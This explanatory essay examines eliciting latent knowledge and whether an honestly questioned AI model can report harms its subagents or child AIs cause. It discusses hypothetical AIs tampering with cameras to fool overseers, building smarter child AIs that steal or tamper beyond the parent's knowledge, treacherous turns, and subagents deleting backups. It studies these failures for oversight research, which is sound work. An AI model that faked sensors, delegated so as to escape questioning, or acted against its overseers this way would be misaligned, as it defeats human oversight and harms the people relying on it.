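# Harms that an overseen AI model causes through subagents, tools and other systems without knowing it

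## What are latent knowledge and delegation?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI model to report honestly what it knows about the world. Latent knowledge here means whatever the model's internal computation represents, whether or not it appears in the model's output. ELK matters for oversight because people use AI models to choose actions too complicated for a person to check step by step. If overseers could get an honest answer from the model about what its plan will do, they could reject harmful plans without understanding how they work.

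An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions with software. It often hands part of the task to a delegate, which can be another run of a model, a program or a person. Delegates can hand on parts of their own work, forming a delegation chain, and the model at the top of the chain may not know what happens further down.

### The SmartVault and its reporter

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation. Their running example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has so many sensors and actuators, combined in such complicated ways, that its owners cannot operate it, so they have an AI system run it for them. The owners can only watch the room through a camera.

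That system has two parts. The predictor is a trained model that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. The planner searches over a great many action sequences and picks the one whose predicted video scores best. The scores come from another model, which has learned to imitate people's judgments of which predicted videos look good. People therefore only have to judge how things look at the end, without following the actions themselves.

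The camera can show a diamond on the pedestal when the real one is gone. Some action sequences swap the diamond for a fake, and others tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond. The search does not favour sequences that protect the diamond over those that only make the video look right. Christiano and his co-authors think extra cameras are sensible but do not want to depend on them, because a clever enough plan might get past them all, and the owners would be installing sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. On this view, sending a person to look just adds one more sensor. In the worst case, raised in a footnote, the vault, probably working with other AI systems, incapacitates the visitor and writes the visitor's report itself.

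Their alternative uses the predictor's internal computation. To forecast correctly that a tampered camera will show a diamond, that computation must somewhere account for the tampering. The designers therefore add a third part, the reporter, which shares the computation and answers questions in ordinary language. If the reporter honestly answers "no" when asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the owners can reject the plan, even if they never learn how the theft would have happened.

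The difficulty lies in training a reporter that gives that answer. The obvious method is to let a weak AI operate the vault, so that people can see everything that is going on, and to train the reporter on questions they can answer with confidence. The hope is that it will then answer honestly in the cases they cannot follow. But at least two quite different reporters would do perfectly well in this training:

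- The direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out and puts it into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator checks where the diamond is and answers "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack".
- The human simulator takes only the footage, the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person would believe on seeing them, and gives that as its answer.

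In simple cases the person is right, so the human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers and have the same training loss (the measure of error that training reduces). In hard cases their answers differ. Christiano and colleagues give a numerical example in which a robber will take the diamond unless something intervenes. Over the usual run of action sequences, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that all looks well. Some sequences, however, share an innocent-looking feature, such as repeatedly reading one location in memory, that helps to corrupt the camera. The predictor has learned this and assigns those sequences a 49% chance of tampering. The camera will therefore show a safe diamond about half the time. A person who sees the safe diamond but does not understand the memory trick has no reason to prefer either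 explanation, and splits the probability evenly. The human simulator therefore reports a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance that the diamond is safe, while the direct translator reports 49% and about 1%.

Better training data exposes some reporters that simulate a human observer, but not all of them. Suppose a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels what really happened. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer will get some of these cases wrong, since the operator may have used a software flaw that the observer never thought of. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, one who checks every flaw a human could think of, will still match the labels, and it will still fail once the vault's plans go beyond human understanding. Any mistakes in the human labels make the problem worse, because the simulator copies them and the translator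 does not. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50%. The later discussion of questioning every system in a chain covers how well elicitation works on today's models.

### When does a model "know" something?

Christiano and colleagues list informal signs that a model "knows" something, but do not claim to define the word formally. If a model answers *A* when a different answer *A′* is true, and all the signs are present, they count that as strong evidence that the model knew *A′* was the better answer.

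Several of the signs concern the question. It must plainly be about something in the world, *Z*, whose effects people can observe and roughly understand, and the two answers must be far apart. The model must also understand how people use the words involved well enough to answer correctly in cases where people can check. These conditions rule out quibbles over vocabulary.

The remaining signs tie knowledge to training, and they matter most for delegation. Which outputs achieve a low training loss must depend on *Z*. Some feature of the model's computation must reliably track *Z*, and this tracking must be part of the reason the model achieves a low loss. Finally, the same feature must make the model's output on this particular input score better in the real world, where *A′* is true, than it would in a world where *A* was the better answer.

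Camera tampering passes easily because it affects future footage. A predictor that didn't track tampering would forecast the footage badly, and training would push it to do better. By contrast, training doesn't push the predictor to represent what the robber had for breakfast if that makes no difference to anything the camera records. The predictor might represent it anyway, since the signs are evidence of knowledge and not necessary conditions for it. But we can no longer argue that the predictor *must* know it, so we can't be sure there is any knowledge to elicit.

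Christiano and his co-authors also ask only for "narrow" elicitation, which covers questions that already mean something to the person asking and whose right answer would be clear to anyone who understood what was happening. The model does not have to teach people new concepts or rule on borderline cases. For example, if tiny machines in someone's brain tipped their "random" choice of the number 7, the model is allowed to attribute the choice to chance. But if the machines made the person say that Paris is the capital of France, the model would be plainly wrong to answer that the person learned this at school.

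The aim is to distinguish cases where things look normal for ordinary reasons from cases where someone has deliberately made them look normal. A chair that has stood in the room all day and a replacement chosen to match it may look the same on camera, but a narrow question tells them apart. The authors think this might be enough to use powerful AI safely, because people who are alive, well and free to think can leave the harder questions for later. Most questions about harm from delegation are narrow in this sense, such as whether a program deleted a hospital's records or broke into another company's computers, but it is hard to find a system that knows the answers.

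### How AI agents delegate

Unlike the SmartVault's AI, AI agents in 2026 often don't plan everything themselves. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) describes the basic loop that such agents run, in which the model writes a step of reasoning, calls a tool, reads the result, and reasons again until it finishes or gets stuck. Each round adds to the model's context, the text it can read as it works. The context has a size limit, and the model's reasoning tends to get worse even before the context is full, as stale material builds up.

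Models delegate largely because a single session can reliably hold only so much information. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026) set AI agents to turn a theorem of quantum physics into a computer-checked proof. They found that no single session could reliably hold the source papers, the existing library of proofs, the state of the work and the intended theorem all at once, so they used an orchestrator, a model that splits a task among subagents and combines their results. A subagent is a separate run of an AI model, started by another model to do part of its task. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, noted in March that coding agents from many companies supported this pattern.

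A subagent call begins with four choices, which Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *AORCHESTRA* as a tuple, Φ = (*I*, *C*, *T*, *M*). *I* is the instruction, which states the goal and what counts as success. *C* is the context, the background material the subagent works from. *T* is the set of tools it may use, and *M* is the model that runs it. In their system, the orchestrator can only delegate, with some choice of Φ, or finish with an answer. Other systems also let the orchestrator act on the outside world directly, and let people fix some of the four choices in advance.

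The next step is to hand the task to the subagent. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the orchestrating model does this by writing a task message. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, this message is the only content that the orchestrator passes down. The subagent also gets its own standing instructions, definitions of its tools and, usually, the project's general instruction files. It does not get the orchestrator's conversation with the user or the results of earlier tool calls. If the user said an hour ago that one database must stay untouched, and the orchestrator leaves this out of the message, the subagent may have no way of knowing it. The one exception is a "fork", a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation so far.

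The subagent then works in its own context, where it may read dozens of files, run commands, make changes, hit errors and try something else. By default it does this in the background while the orchestrator carries on. None of these steps enters the orchestrator's context, even when the subagent is a fork. The orchestrator receives the returned report, which in Claude Code is the subagent's final message. In the system of Ruan and colleagues, the report is typically a short summary, any relevant files, and error messages if the work failed. Claude Code keeps the full transcript in a separate file. The orchestrator may condense the returned report again before answering the user.

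Information can be lost between a subagent and its orchestrator without anyone intending it. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of AI search systems, includes a case in which an orchestrator sends a subagent to the World Bank's website for figures on economic growth. The site blocks automated visitors, so the subagent cannot open the page, and the orchestrator never learns of the failure unless the subagent mentions it. Instructing subagents to report such failures brought only limited gains. *SearchSwarm* (2026), which trains models to delegate research tasks, deals with a related weakness. If a returned report cites no sources, the orchestrator cannot tell a well-supported finding from an invented one. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, Claude Code scans each returned report for text that imitates its own system messages, and labels the report as carrying no authority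 from the user. This helps protect against instructions hidden in a report, but it does not check that the report is true or complete.

Subagents can start their own subagents, forming chains of delegation. Claude Code allows three layers below the main agent by default and twenty subagents at a time, with no cap on the total over a session. OpenAI's Codex was more restrictive in May 2026. OpenAI's *Subagents* gives a default depth of one layer, and Codex started subagents only when the user asked. By September, OpenAI offered an Ultra setting that lets ChatGPT delegate suitable work on its own initiative.

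The first model has more control over a subagent than over any other delegate, because it usually writes the subagent's instructions and often picks its tools. A tool is a program, such as a search engine or a command that deletes files, that the model calls with inputs in a fixed format. A tool has no goal to interpret, but the model sees only what the tool returns, which may not include everything the tool did. Another AI system, such as a travel company's booking agent, runs under its own operator's instructions. The first model can make requests of it but cannot choose which model it runs on or read its context. A person who agrees to collect a parcel or approve a payment has knowledge and motives that aren't recorded in any log, and can notice something wrong and refuse.

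Suppose elicitation works perfectly on the overseen model, the one the overseers can question. The vault's owners ask it whether the diamond will be safe tonight. The model has handed the night's work to a subagent, which has passed part of it to an outside service. It answers truthfully, based on the instructions it wrote and the messages it got back. If the theft happens inside the outside service, the owners may have asked the right question of a model that does not know the answer. Christiano and colleagues mentioned a related case, in which a model designs and runs a new AI, but left it for later work. It is unclear how serious this problem is, because a model that forecasts the results of its plan well may need to know a good deal about its delegates, and the overseers might be able to question the delegates too. But the first model can honestly report only what it knows, which leaves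 open how much its answer protects the overseers when a delegate causes the harm.

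## Can an honest answer about a delegating plan still mislead?

In February 2022 Adam Shimi posted *Is ELK enough?* on the Alignment Forum, reporting joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles. The post assumes that someone has solved ELK and built the direct translator. Shimi argues that the owners of the SmartVault could still be told that the diamond is in the vault when it is gone, for example if the plan hands the work to another AI. This could happen even though the plan contains all the information needed to work out where the diamond ends up, and the diamond's position is not a borderline matter.

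### A predictor that stops tracking the diamond

The argument starts with a plan that involves no delegation. The vault tampers with every sensor, in a way nobody can detect through the sensors, and makes them show the readings they would have given if the vault had done nothing. Shimi calls this "going into the matrix". Anything can happen afterwards, as long as nothing ever undoes the tampering. In some versions a robber takes the diamond, and in others it stays where it is.

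Once the plan has permanently faked the camera feed, the real diamond does not affect any later image. If *o* is the footage, *p* is a plan of this type and *d* is the real diamond's position, then P(*o* | *p*, *d*) = P(*o* | *p*) for every *d*. A predictor that works out *d* will forecast the footage no better than one that ignores *d*.

The predictor still has to forecast the diamond on the screen. That diamond behaves exactly as the real one would have if nobody had touched it, and the predictor already has a part of its computation that models an undisturbed diamond. It can save computation by using that part to predict the picture and not modeling the real diamond. Shimi calls a predictor that takes this shortcut "lazy". The direct translator finds only one diamond in the predictor's computation. It translates that part correctly, but the part no longer represents the real diamond, so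 the translator answers "yes" for every plan of this type, whether or not the robber came.

Shimi claims only that this design seems possible, saves some effort and forecasts perfectly well, not that predictors are likely to use it. It is therefore hard to rule out for anyone who wants a worst-case guarantee. Designers also can't simply make the predictor track everything, because Christiano and colleagues require a solution to ELK to run in about the same time as the original system, and following every object that the forecasts don't need could take far longer.

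It is debatable whether a flat "yes" is an honest answer here. The shortcut works only if the tampering never ends, so the predictor must know that the plan tampers with the sensors. A reporter that took this into account would say that it can't tell where the diamond is. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what would push a system towards that answer. An AI answers questions about the weather from one station's reports, and learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". Because the developers check its answers against a different station, a capable system ignores the gauge and estimates the wind from what is usual there or from the other measurements. The SmartVault's predictor has no such independent check, because the plan has faked the sensors used to grade it.

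The owners can avoid this problem by asking a different question, "Have the sensors been tampered with?" The predictor contains the answer, the reporter outputs it, and the owners reject the plan. They have to ask before the plan runs, because a system could fake the sensors and then keep no record of having done so. Shimi considers this an improvement but finds it disturbing that a simple question about a physical object needed a more abstract one to back it up. If other plans need other questions, the owners must know all of them before they can trust a "yes".

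### The plan that builds a child AI

Shimi's next plan gets past the question about the sensors by building a new AI, the child, which is strictly smarter than the predictor. The predictor can't work out exactly what the child will do, but can forecast that the camera will keep showing what it would have shown if the vault had done nothing. Shimi compares this to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, where you can't predict his next move but can predict that you will lose.

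A lazy predictor stops tracking even earlier in this case. Once the child exists, the picture will look the same whatever the child does, so the predictor doesn't need to work out whether the child fakes the sensors, let alone where the diamond goes. If the owners ask about the diamond, the reporter's answer is still "yes". If they ask whether anyone has tampered with the sensors, its answer may now be "no", because the predictor forecasts the picture with its model of an ordinary vault and may not represent any tampering. Shimi is less sure of this step than of the others, but finds it plausible.

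In the earlier plan, the tampering was one of the plan's own steps. Here the plan contains only the building of the child, and any tampering is the child's later choice. The owners therefore need to ask something like "Does the plan build a child AI that could tamper with the sensors?" Shimi thinks that the reporter could answer this, because the predictor must know something about what the child might do in order to be confident about the picture. On Shimi's account, a perfect reporter attached to a lazy predictor would answer as follows:

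| Question | Plan that fakes the sensors | Plan that builds a child AI |
|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond in the vault? | "Yes", even if it is gone | "Yes", even if it is gone |
| Have the sensors been tampered with? | "Yes" | Possibly "no" |
| Does the plan build an AI that could tamper with them? | "No" | "Yes" |

Shimi leaves the next level as an exercise for the reader, and acknowledges that neither example shows the problem is unsolvable, since in each one some question would have revealed the danger. The worry is that there may always be another question the owners need to ask, so they could not know when they had asked enough.

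### Could one question cover every case?

Two steps are weak evidence that the series is endless, and a sufficiently general question might end it. Christiano and colleagues had already described one, which is to ask *why* the picture looks normal. Ordinarily, it looks normal because the diamond is on the pedestal and the camera works. If something else is responsible, the reporter can give the owners enough warning by saying that something beyond their understanding produced the picture, without describing what it was.

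Wentworth, one of Shimi's collaborators, took a similar approach in *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, posted the same day. The post focuses on whether the predictor expects a screen in front of the camera, as a test case for detecting any plan that separates what the sensors show from what people care about.

The "why" question works well for the child AI as Shimi describes it. If the predictor forecasts a normal picture because the child will ensure one, an honest explanation of the picture will mention the child, which warns the owners.

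Christiano and colleagues also give an example of a series of questions that ends. Suppose people ask an AI to put a strawberry on a plate. They may be unsure whether the object it produces counts as a strawberry, so they ask where it came from. If it came from a plant, they ask where the plant came from, and so on back to a strawberry plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. This series ends because there was a time before the AI acted. Shimi's series runs forward, through agents that may build further agents, and has no such end.

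But asking why the picture looks normal exposes only harm that someone had to hide from the camera. Suppose the child leaves the vault alone and breaks into a bank across town. The picture looks normal because the vault is untouched, the reporter gives that reason, and the owners learn nothing about the bank. To find out, they would have to ask about the bank or about everything the child will do, and the predictor may not have the answer to either question. This matters more for AI agents than for the vault, because agents can affect many things that their users are not watching.

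Asking what extra cameras would show does not help much either. In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Christiano considers a predictor trained to forecast the readings of any sensor that people describe, including sensors that nobody has installed. If the AI looks for sensors and tampers with every one it finds, it would have tampered with the extra camera too, had it been installed. The correct prediction of what that camera would have shown may then be a faked picture.

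The owners could keep asking whether the plan builds an AI that could tamper with the sensors. This question catches Shimi's child, but it also flags many useful plans, because they too hand work to something that *could* do harm. Suppose that 1% of plans that delegate to a capable AI end in tampering. The reporter honestly answers "yes" for every plan that delegates this way, so the owners are left with a 1% chance of tampering and no way to pick out the bad plans. They can reject every such plan, which is safe but gives up the benefits of delegating. Otherwise they need to know what this particular delegate *will* do, which the predictor could not forecast.

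### Can a model exploit what it does not know?

A commenter on Shimi's post raised a more basic objection. Christiano and colleagues set out to guarantee that a model that solves ELK won't give an answer it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. The commenter agreed that such a model could give false or empty answers about things it doesn't know, and that both of Shimi's plans were examples of this. But the commenter argued that a model can't use a fact it doesn't know to carry out a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is in a position to act against its overseers, and asked how the plans would lead to disaster.

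This is a good reply if the danger is that the overseen model itself is plotting, but a weaker one if the danger comes from the child, which may know where the diamond is even though its parent does not. For this case, the commenter separately asked how the child was built and why an AI that people could question had not applied the same safety methods to it.

Whether it could have done so depends on the delegate. A model that trains a new AI from scratch might be able to build in a way of questioning it, but a model that sends a request to another company's booking agent cannot. Even a model that builds its own child may have no incentive to make it safe. In the SmartVault, a safety step in the child's training would not improve the predicted video, so the owners would have to ask for that step or score plans on whether they include it.

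A plan can also exploit the predictor's ignorance even if no part of the system knows it. If the vault's planner is a simple brute-force search, it has no knowledge to hide. In the earlier numerical example, the chance of stopping the robber and the chance of fooling the sensors were each 1%. If the reporter cannot tell these outcomes apart, it approves both equally. A search that picks at random among the approved results will then lose the diamond half the time, since 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.5.

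### The dispute over access to the planner

Shimi replied to the commenter that the predictor and the planner are treated as separate in the argument, so the planner could prepare a treacherous turn without the predictor knowing. The predictor could in principle find out, but it would not need to in order to make its forecasts.

The commenter had a different design in mind, in which a single neural network does most of its computation in shared layers and three small parts called heads use the results. The predictor head learns from raw data, the planner head learns from people's ratings of its actions, and the reporter head learns through whatever method solves ELK. The hope is that almost all the relevant knowledge is in the shared layers, where the reporter can access it. As a further safeguard, the designers could also give the reporter the planner's outputs, weights (the numbers that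 training adjusts) and activations (the values it computes as it runs).

Shimi agreed that the examples "wouldn't really apply" to a system like this. On this revised view, the post shows how hard ELK is for overseers who lack access to the planner. Shimi added that the original ELK report does not state that overseers need this access. Developers would therefore have to ensure they could always train or observe the planner, or else deal with the endless questions.

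A footnote in the ELK report comes close to stating that need. For simplicity, Christiano and colleagues assume a brute-force search, but they note that a more interesting system might use learned models to choose actions or estimate their value, in which case "we would care about ELK for each of them". They leave this complication out because they do not think it changes the basic picture. Shimi's argument gives some reason to doubt that, since a learned planner could contain information about its plan that the predictor does not need to represent.

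Another participant in the comments doubted that a separate planner was dangerous. This participant understood the original design to mean that the planner uses the reporter to grade its plans and picks the one in which the diamond is most clearly safe, and asked why that would put the planner under any pressure to find a plan that only looks good. The reply was that the planner has information about how and why it chose the plan, which the predictor lacks. Similarly, plagiarism is easy to commit but hard to detect from the finished text alone. Having the planner offer several plans and letting the reporter choose would not help, because all of them would come from the same planner.

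In the design that this reply favoured, the planner proposes actions, people consult the reporter about the likely consequences, and their ratings then train the planner. In the worst case, the overseers might still have to search an exponentially large set of computations that the planner could have performed, unless they had hints such as its activations. This standard is related to ascription universality, which the later discussion of questioning every system covers.

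### When no part of the model knows

When a plan involves delegation, access to the planner reveals less than Shimi's concession suggests. If the planner builds the child to steal the diamond, it represents the theft somewhere, and a reporter that can read the planner can reveal it. But the planner might build the child to guard the vault more efficiently, and the child might then steal the diamond for its own reasons. In that case, the reporter can read every layer of the overseen model without finding a theft, because the child decides to steal later, in a computation the reporter can't read.

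Friedl and colleagues make this more precise by drawing an agent's situation as a diagram of variables connected by arrows. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent has that information when it decides. A variable is latent for an agent if no arrow runs from it to the agent's decision. They point out that ELK is about what is latent for the people asking the questions, which may or may not also be latent for the model. In one of their examples, astronomers had inferred the existence of Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle observed the planet in 1846 through a telescope, which added an arrow to his decision.

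Connecting the reporter to the planner also adds an arrow, but from the planner rather than the child. What the child will do remains latent for both the owners and the model they are questioning. The model can still make an informed guess, as astronomers did about Neptune. Christiano and colleagues suggest that an AI may be able to reason abstractly about an adversary and the kind of thing it would aim for, without foreseeing any particular action. They hope this would help the AI protect people from manipulation, but call the idea "plausible but far from certain".

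Shimi also assumes a perfect reporter, which developers may be unable to guarantee. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The obstacle is again the human simulator, which can perform just as well as an honest reporter. The theorem does not cover methods that examine the model's internal computation, and it does not establish how often training would fail.

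Overseers could have trouble telling the two problems apart. If a reporter says that the diamond is safe when it is gone, the reporter might be dishonest, or it might be honest and the model might not know that the diamond is gone. Better training for honesty could fix only the first problem.

Christiano noticed early on that an AI may act outside the system that people are watching. Some people had proposed that overseers run experiments to check for tampering. They hoped to use the same sensors and motors that the AI relied on, since an AI that corrupted those would presumably undermine its own ability to act. Christiano replies in the Alignment Research Center post that the AI may no longer depend on them, because it may have built tools, "other autonomous processes, or other copies of itself". Christiano lists this among the ways the proposals could fail, and claims only that these failures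 are possible.

By 2026 part of this had become routine, since a subagent is often another run of the same model. The copy is no smarter than its parent, so Shimi's reason for the parent's ignorance does not apply. But the copy works in a separate context, so the parent may still not know what the copy did.

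## How much can a model know about its delegate?

Suppose an orchestrator asks a subagent to free up space on a company's server, and the subagent deletes the only backup of the customer records. The overseers then ask, through a perfect reporter, whether the subagent destroyed anything important. The honest answer depends on what the orchestrator knows:

- It may know the harmful act, because it ordered the deletion or because the returned report mentions it. The reporter can answer "yes" and name the files.
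- It may know only the delegate's tendencies. It has not learned what happened this time, but it knows that such subagents delete something important in about 2% of these jobs. The reporter can answer "probably not" and give the odds.
- It may know only that harm is possible. It gave the subagent permission to delete files and cannot estimate how often this goes wrong. The reporter can answer "it could have", which is equally true of every other job with that permission.
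- It may have no idea. Perhaps nothing in its computation represents the fact that the folder it named contains a backup. The reporter can only answer "no", or "not as far as the model knows".

Solving ELK therefore exposes the deletion only if the model knows about it. Asking a language model whether the folder might hold a backup can sometimes prompt it to consider that possibility, but the overseers must first have thought of backups themselves.

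Before the subagent starts work, the orchestrator can rarely know about a harmful act it did not order, because the subagent's choices depend on what it finds as it works. At most, the orchestrator can usually know the subagent's tendencies.

### Predicting the result but not the steps

A model can know a good deal about the result of a task it delegates without knowing the steps its delegate will take. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the Read the Sequences website, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can predict that you will arrive even though you can't predict any of the turns your friend will take.

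Yudkowsky calls this situation Vingean uncertainty when the other party is more intelligent than you. The name comes from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write a story about a mind far beyond his own. The entry *Vingean uncertainty* on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. If you could predict all of Deep Blue's moves, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making them yourself. A weaker player therefore can't foresee the moves but can still foresee the defeat, as in Shimi's comparison with Magnus Carlsen.

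Your expectation that Deep Blue will win is more than a vague guess about its moves. An imaginary program, "RandomBlue", shows the difference. It chooses each move at random, using the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue's possible moves. At each turn you have the same expectations about both programs' next move, but you expect to lose only to Deep Blue. If RandomBlue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably blundered, whereas Deep Blue making the same move has probably found something you missed.

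Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares applied this idea to AI systems that build their own successors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, summarised their work in *New report* (2015). They use the term Vingean reflection for the task of reasoning about a smarter successor. An agent must do this in abstract terms, because if it could predict the successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart. They argue that expected utility maximisation, the usual model of a rational agent, does not capture this kind of reasoning. In its research agenda, MIRI says that engineers might verify that a military drone's program obeys its rules of engagement, but that checking an artificial general, which must run a whole war, is a different problem.

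Yudkowsky's airport prediction relies on knowing that the friend wants you to catch your flight, plans well enough and knows the city. It also covers only the destination, so you can be sure of arriving without knowing whether the friend will run a red light. Similarly, the orchestrator can be confident that the server will have more free space without knowing which files the subagent will delete to free it. Side effects happen along the way, so confidence that a delegate will succeed is little help in predicting them.

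Vinge's argument does not apply to a copy of the model, but predicting what a copy will do is still impractical. To do so, the orchestrator would need the files and web pages the copy is about to find, and it would have to do the copy's work itself, which would defeat the purpose of delegating.

### Reasoning about what a delegate wants

Christiano and colleagues use an imagined case to explain how abstract reasoning about an adversary might protect people from manipulation. A brilliant marketer who wants the world to make more paperclips carefully chooses a ten-second advertisement. Five years after watching it, a person decides to devote their life to paperclips and sees nothing wrong with how they reached this decision. Narrow elicitation does not help either, because it cannot distinguish a clever plan that people don't understand from random noise.

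The proposed defence is to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the person had watched a different advertisement. They had no strong preference beforehand about which one to watch, and after almost any of the others they would have thought the paperclip project a bad idea. This makes the outcome suspicious, even if nobody can explain how the advertisement worked.

This requires the AI to predict what would have happened if the marketer had chosen differently. An AI as sophisticated as the marketer might be able to do this directly. If the AI can reason about the marketer only in the abstract, the authors hope that the same reasoning will also apply to the choices the marketer didn't make.

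They doubt that an AI can defend anyone against an adversary if it has never considered that one might exist. Even an AI that has considered this may be unable to answer counterfactual questions, and getting those answers may require going beyond ELK. Such questions are relatively easy when the AI is comparing its own actions, but much harder when another agent is choosing, even if that agent is a future copy of the AI.

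The defence also depends on someone choosing actions to bring about an unusual result. That fits a scheming delegate, but not a subagent that carelessly deletes a backup. Imagining the subagent's other possible runs would only show that most go well and a few don't. To estimate how many go badly, the model needs evidence about how such subagents behave.

### Where knowledge of tendencies comes from

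Orchestrators do get some of this evidence. According to Zhu and colleagues, an orchestrator needs to know only a subagent's identity and what kinds of task it handles well. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of orchestrators, counts it as a failure if an orchestrator ignores the model card, a document describing the model, when choosing a subagent. But an orchestrator can know that a subagent is good at managing files without knowing how often it deletes the wrong ones.

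One might expect a model to know the tendencies of its own copy particularly well. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested something close to this. They measured how twelve models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, behaved under varying conditions in nine evaluations. One evaluation, for instance, recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. They then compared several ways of predicting these rates:

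| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with measured behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's prediction about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction about "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The models predicted their own behaviour no better than they predicted that of AI agents in general, and frontier models showed no detectable improvement in self-knowledge. The models were also biased in their own favour. When they had only a description, they put their own rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points below those of a generic agent. An orchestrator therefore has little special insight into a copy of itself, and overseers should give little weight to its assurance that the copy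 would never behave harmfully.

Measuring other models is not always a good substitute. Models differed most in evaluations of whether agents follow policies while carrying out tasks, and in one of these, other models' behaviour did not help predict how a given model would behave. Blandfort and Pawar caution that self-prediction may do badly in agent evaluations because the models see only the opening state of a long interaction. But an orchestrator writing a task message is in much the same position.

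Even a complete record of a delegate's past behaviour may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an agent that chooses whatever its internal model of the world predicts will work best. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and observers know exactly how patients fare under each. The AI must then treat patients whose blood pressure another drug holds fixed. Two internal models fit all the earlier observations, so the observers can't tell which one the AI has. For these new patients, one model favours the first treatment and the other favours the second.

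Observing an AI in several environments narrows the possibilities. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that part of its environment has changed, and not how, observers can't rule out any decision with certainty. They may still have good reason to think one decision more likely. Some evidence also suggests that prediction gets easier as models improve. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's beliefs from some of its answers and used them to predict its other decisions. More capable models acted more consistently on their beliefs, so predicting their decisions required less information about each setting.

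A model may predict well on average and still miss the rare cases that matter. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played out nuclear crises and forecast their opponent's action each turn. The forecasts were often accurate, but some were badly wrong at the most important moments. On a scale where nuclear posturing scores 175 and a strategic nuclear threat scores 850, Claude's forecasts in open-ended games were off by 85 points on average. GPT-5.2's were off by 97, and it systematically underestimated its opponents' aggression.

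### What training pushes a model to track

Tracking the real diamond would not have lowered the lazy predictor's training loss, and the same can be true of tracking a delegate's side effects. Let *m* be everything the orchestrator has seen, including its own task message, let *r* be the returned report, and let *h* record whether the delegate caused some side effect. If P(*r* | *m*, *h*) = P(*r* | *m*) for both values of *h*, then tracking *h* does not lower the loss of a model trained only to predict reports. The usual design of subagents makes this more likely, because the orchestrator sees nothing of the work except the report.

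A similar result holds for a model that uses reports to plan. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. It calls two models value equivalent if they give the same result whenever the agent adds an action's immediate reward to the estimated value of what follows. If the lost backup affects neither quantity, a model that omits it plans just as well and may be simpler. As the agent must evaluate more ways of acting and more kinds of outcome, fewer models remain equivalent, until only a perfect description of the environment is left. An orchestrator that later has to restore the customer records would therefore have a reason to track the backup.

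This suggests that broadly capable agents should know more about their delegates. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent able to achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. If an action has probability *P* of leading to some state, the estimate *P̂* that one can recover from the agent's choices satisfies

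|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

where *n* is the greatest number of steps in the goals and *δ* is how far the agent may fall short of the best possible success rate. Rare events are the weak point. For an event with a 2% chance and an agent that does at least 90% as well as possible, the bound rules out an estimate of zero only once the goals reach about 110 steps. The proof also assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, whereas an orchestrator may see only a report.

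The loss argument shows only that one source of pressure is missing. Real orchestrators are language models trained on a great deal of other text, which may include accounts of agents deleting the wrong files. They may have learned that such harm is possible, and roughly how common it is, even if no report has ever mentioned it.

### What fifty clean reports show

Many side effects appear in reports some of the time. Suppose a delegate does hidden harm in 2% of tasks. A check catches 30% of these harms, always shows them in the returned report, and never raises a false alarm. Suppose also that tasks are independent of one another, as are the check's successes, and that the orchestrator knows both rates. After a clean report, the chance that the task involved harm is

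(0.02 × 0.7) / (0.02 × 0.7 + 0.98) = 0.014 / 0.994 ≈ 1.4%.

One clean report therefore lowers the risk only from 2% to 1.4%. Over fifty tasks, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64% before any reports arrive, and still 1 − (0.98/0.994)⁵⁰ ≈ 51% if all fifty reports are clean.

The model's honest answer now depends on how the overseers word the question. If they ask for a yes or no on each task, its best answer is "no" all fifty times, and each "no" has a 98.6% chance of being right. If they ask whether the delegate did harm in *any* of the fifty tasks, its best answer is "yes". Both answers are honest and follow from the same knowledge. The model would also answer "no" if asked whether it knows of any harm and "yes" if asked whether there could have been any, whatever the odds. The overseers learn most by asking for a probability and stating which tasks it should cover.

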